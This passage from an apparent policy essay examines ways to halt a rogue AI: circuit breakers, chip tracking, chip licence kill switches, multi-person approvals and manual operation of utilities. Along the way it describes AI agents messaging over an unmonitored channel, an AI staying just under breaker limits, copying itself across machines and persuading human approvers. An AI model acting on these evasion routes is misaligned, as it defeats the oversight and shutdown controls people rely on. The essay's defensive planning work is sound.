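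An AI company could set similar limits on things it can count. OpenAI had intended each July agent to work alone, so a breaker that tripped on any message between agents could have stopped the test on the first day of messaging, but only if OpenAI had been monitoring the channel the agents found. For a whole country's network, there is no agreed measure of lost control that could trigger a breaker as the share index does.

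A known threshold can also change behaviour. China introduced market-wide halts in January 2016 and suspended them after they closed the market early on two of the first four trading days. Many observers blamed the early closures on investors rushing to sell before trading stopped. An AI that knew a breaker's limit could likewise rush to act before the breaker tripped, or stay just below the limit.

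A nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown inserts control rods into the core and stops the chain reaction within seconds. In many designs, electromagnets hold the rods up, so they drop if the power fails. This is the kind of fail-safe design Gruetzemacher wants. But just after shutdown the fuel still gives off about 6 or 7% of its full-power heat and needs cooling. At Fukushima in 2011, the three running reactors shut down correctly after an earthquake, then melted down because a tsunami had cut power to their cooling systems.

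A hospital's patients likewise still need treatment after it is disconnected, so disconnection is a poor default for equipment that has to keep working. The comparison with a reactor is also less apt when an AI resists, because the AI may be able to copy itself to other machines, while a chain reaction can't copy itself to another reactor.

Breakers can also cause accidents. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, applies the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that some accidents are inevitable in complex, tightly connected systems, even with safety devices, because failures combine in ways nobody foresees. The 60 Virginia data centres that switched to backup power in July 2024 did so to protect themselves, but their combined switch endangered the grid. Operators therefore need to test breakers together as well as one at a time.

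### Knowing where the chips are

A government can shut down only hardware it can find. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, treat chip location as the basis for most ways of stopping dangerous AI. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and which wants a worldwide halt to the development of the most advanced AI. Most of their paper concerns such a planned halt, but an appendix lists what an emergency shutdown would need:

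- **Tracing:** responders find the machines running the AI, for example through its internet address.
- **Limits on spread:** cloud providers, financial services and online job sites check that their customers are real people, and owners fix vulnerabilities in advance.
- **A means of shutdown:** this is fairly straightforward in data centres, but may not be feasible if the AI has spread across personal computers.
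- **Breakers on other systems:** stock markets, power grids and supply chains can stop one failure from causing others.

Barnett and colleagues rate how ready each technique is. Authorities could already track chip shipments and inspect data centres. Concentrating AI chips in registered data centres would take significant work. In their assessment, neither chips that report their own location nor controls on consumer computers had working prototypes yet.

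Location tracking has since advanced. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, offers software called Fleet Intelligence that can show where its chips are running. On 30 November 2026, Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* reported that Nvidia would require specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States to use it. Nvidia had not given a start date or said what would happen to companies that refused. The software covers more than 100,000 chips, a small share of the millions in use. Jacobs points out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that it cannot turn off a chip.

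Congress may go further. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that congressional leaders agreed in early December to include the Chip Security Act in the annual defence bill. The act would require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sent abroad.

These measures are meant to catch smugglers and would help less against a rogue AI. A hijacked server would still be at its proper address and appear to be under its lawful owner's control. Responders could use a register to find out which operators to call, but they would still have to work out which of the operators' machines the AI was using. A few hundred chips, enough to direct a large botnet, would be easy to miss among millions.

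MIRI's *Summary* argues for building the whole system, which it calls an "off switch", before countries agree on whether to use it, because construction could take years. That is a good reason to prepare early, but a more complete system also gives more power to whoever controls it. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that their measures would greatly expand governments' authority over AI.

### Chips that stop without permission

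A more direct approach is to build the off switch into the chip. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) explains that a "stop" signal would be unreliable because the chip's owner controls what information reaches the chip and could block the signal. A licence that expires avoids this problem because the chip stops unless it receives a new one.

Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes putting thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, in each chip. Every block controls some essential operation and renews its permission in four steps:

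1. The block generates a random number and sends it to the authorising body, probably through the chip's owner.
2. The authorising body uses a secret key to sign a licence for that number.
3. The block checks the signature and adds to its stored allowance of operations.
4. Each operation uses up some of the allowance, and the block stops working when none is left.

The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old licence. An attacker would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the chip around them. A block needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would need 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion on an Nvidia H100. The allowance also starts at zero whenever the chip is switched on, so the chip would need a new licence after even a brief loss of power.

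With a three-day licence, an AI could keep running for up to three days after the authorities refused to renew it. If its copies doubled daily, there could be eight times as many by then. A shorter licence would stop the AI sooner but make legitimate users more vulnerable to network failures. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup.

Chip licences would therefore work badly alongside an internet shutdown. If the shutdown outlasted the licences, every licensed chip would stop unless a courier could deliver a new licence, including the chips running defenders' own AI tools. Authorities would also need to know which chips to refuse, because a hijacked chip would request its licence in the usual way, and refusing every chip would in effect shut down AI computing worldwide.

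Nvidia opposes chip kill switches altogether. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it calls them a gift to hackers and a single point of failure, and notes that medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems use its chips. The objection has merit because anyone who stole the licensing key could keep dangerous chips running, and destroying every copy of the key would permanently disable the chips. Petrie proposes requiring several independent parties to use the key together, giving different batches of chips different keys, and storing backups in several places. These precautions reduce the risk of theft or loss but don't prevent the key's lawful holders from abusing it.

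A complete stop may also be unnecessary. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) proposes hardware that slows AI work by an adjustable amount, because a full kill switch would disrupt everything else on the same system. Slowing the chips would give responders more time and reduce the disruption from a false alarm, though a slowed AI could still do harm.

None of this would help soon. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews 20 kinds of hardware control and finds enforcement built into chips among the least developed. He cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop one such system and another four years to deploy it widely. If work began in January 2027, the controls would be widespread between mid-2032 and early 2035. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests a possible shortcut,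 which is to add licences to existing chips by updating their built-in software, but someone with physical access to a chip could probably defeat these more easily.

### Limits that no intelligence can remove

Most defences assume the attacker will not be clever enough to get past them. In a 2025 RAND report, Vermeer and Heitzenrater proposed basing protection against a superintelligent AI on limits that do not depend on its intelligence. They start with facts from mathematics and physics, combine them into security procedures, and check that people can use these procedures in practice.

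Their main example has two people, Alice and Bob, exchanging a secret message that an AI wants to read. As the AI's assumed abilities grow, Alice and Bob move their keys offline, block radio signals and adopt encryption designed to resist quantum computers. Finally they use a one-time pad, a random key that is as long as the message and is never reused. Alice flips each bit of the message wherever the key has a 1. An intercepted text of n bits then fits all 2^n possible messages equally well, so more computing power can't reveal which one Alice sent.

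But the mathematics protects only the message in transit. Alice and Bob still have to exchange the key in secret, and either could be tricked into giving it away. Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat people as a separate route of attack and would require several people to approve any important action. If an AI has an independent 10% chance of persuading each of three people, its chance of persuading all three is 0.1%. Anyone who refuses can also report the attempt.

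The risk is higher across a whole country. If 1,000 sites each relied on three such people, the chance of at least one site failing would be about 63%. The approvals may also not be independent, because one convincing fake emergency could fool all three people at once.

*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the RAND report, argues that human attackers have already defeated several of the safeguards the report recommends, including air gaps. Repeatedly checking and improving defences could take years, which would be too slow if AI advanced quickly. The commentary also argues that probably no one could protect all the weapons, water supplies, vehicles and power plants that an AI might turn against people. But it says defences that worked would have the important advantage of protecting against everyone's AI, including models that criminals had downloaded.

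The objection is convincing for society as a whole, but physical limits could still protect a few critical controls. Gruetzemacher suggests that large power systems should keep a physical off switch that software cannot override, and that restarting them should require two people to prove their identity in person. An AI could still deceive those two people, but it could not restart the equipment over a network alone.

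### Running essential services by hand

Each of these cuts does less damage if the services it disconnects can keep running offline. Real incidents show that many can, at least for a while.

- **Power:** In December 2015 attackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Staff travelled to substations, operated the switches by hand and restored supply within about six hours.
- **Water:** In September 2024 the water works in Arkansas City, Kansas, switched to manual operation after a security incident and kept supplying safe water.
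- **Hospitals:** In May 2021 Ireland's health service shut down all its IT systems after a ransomware attack. Hospitals worked on paper and cancelled many appointments. Full recovery took about four months, even though the attackers handed over the decryption key within a week.
- **Payments:** Sweden's central bank set July 2026 as its target for letting people buy essentials by card when the terminal is offline. The terminal stores the purchase and sends it to the bank later, so someone has to bear the loss if the customer can't pay.

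These cases are encouraging about the first few days, but in each attack most of the outside world was working normally, so staff could telephone for help, order fuel and borrow equipment. None comes close to testing whether many services could run in isolation at the same time for three months. Manual operation also needs more staff, trained to do it, and a utility that has replaced local operators with remote control may no longer employ them.

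Preparing to operate offline lowers the threshold for disconnecting. In the earlier example of a shutdown that averts 30% of the loss, the threshold would fall from 50% to 17% if offline operation cut the shutdown's cost from $3 trillion to $1 trillion. A threat to disconnect would also be more believable, because an attacker could no longer count on officials being afraid to carry it out. Someone hoping to provoke a shutdown with a false alarm would have less to gain.

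The same preparations help with ordinary failures. A water company that can run its pumps by hand is better protected against criminals, storms and faulty updates as well as rogue AI. It can also test manual operation by disconnecting one pumping station for a weekend, whereas nobody can rehearse a worldwide internet shutdown. Jackson argues that countries and companies that recover well from AI accidents could eventually overtake rivals that adopted AI sooner, because they would keep more of its benefits.
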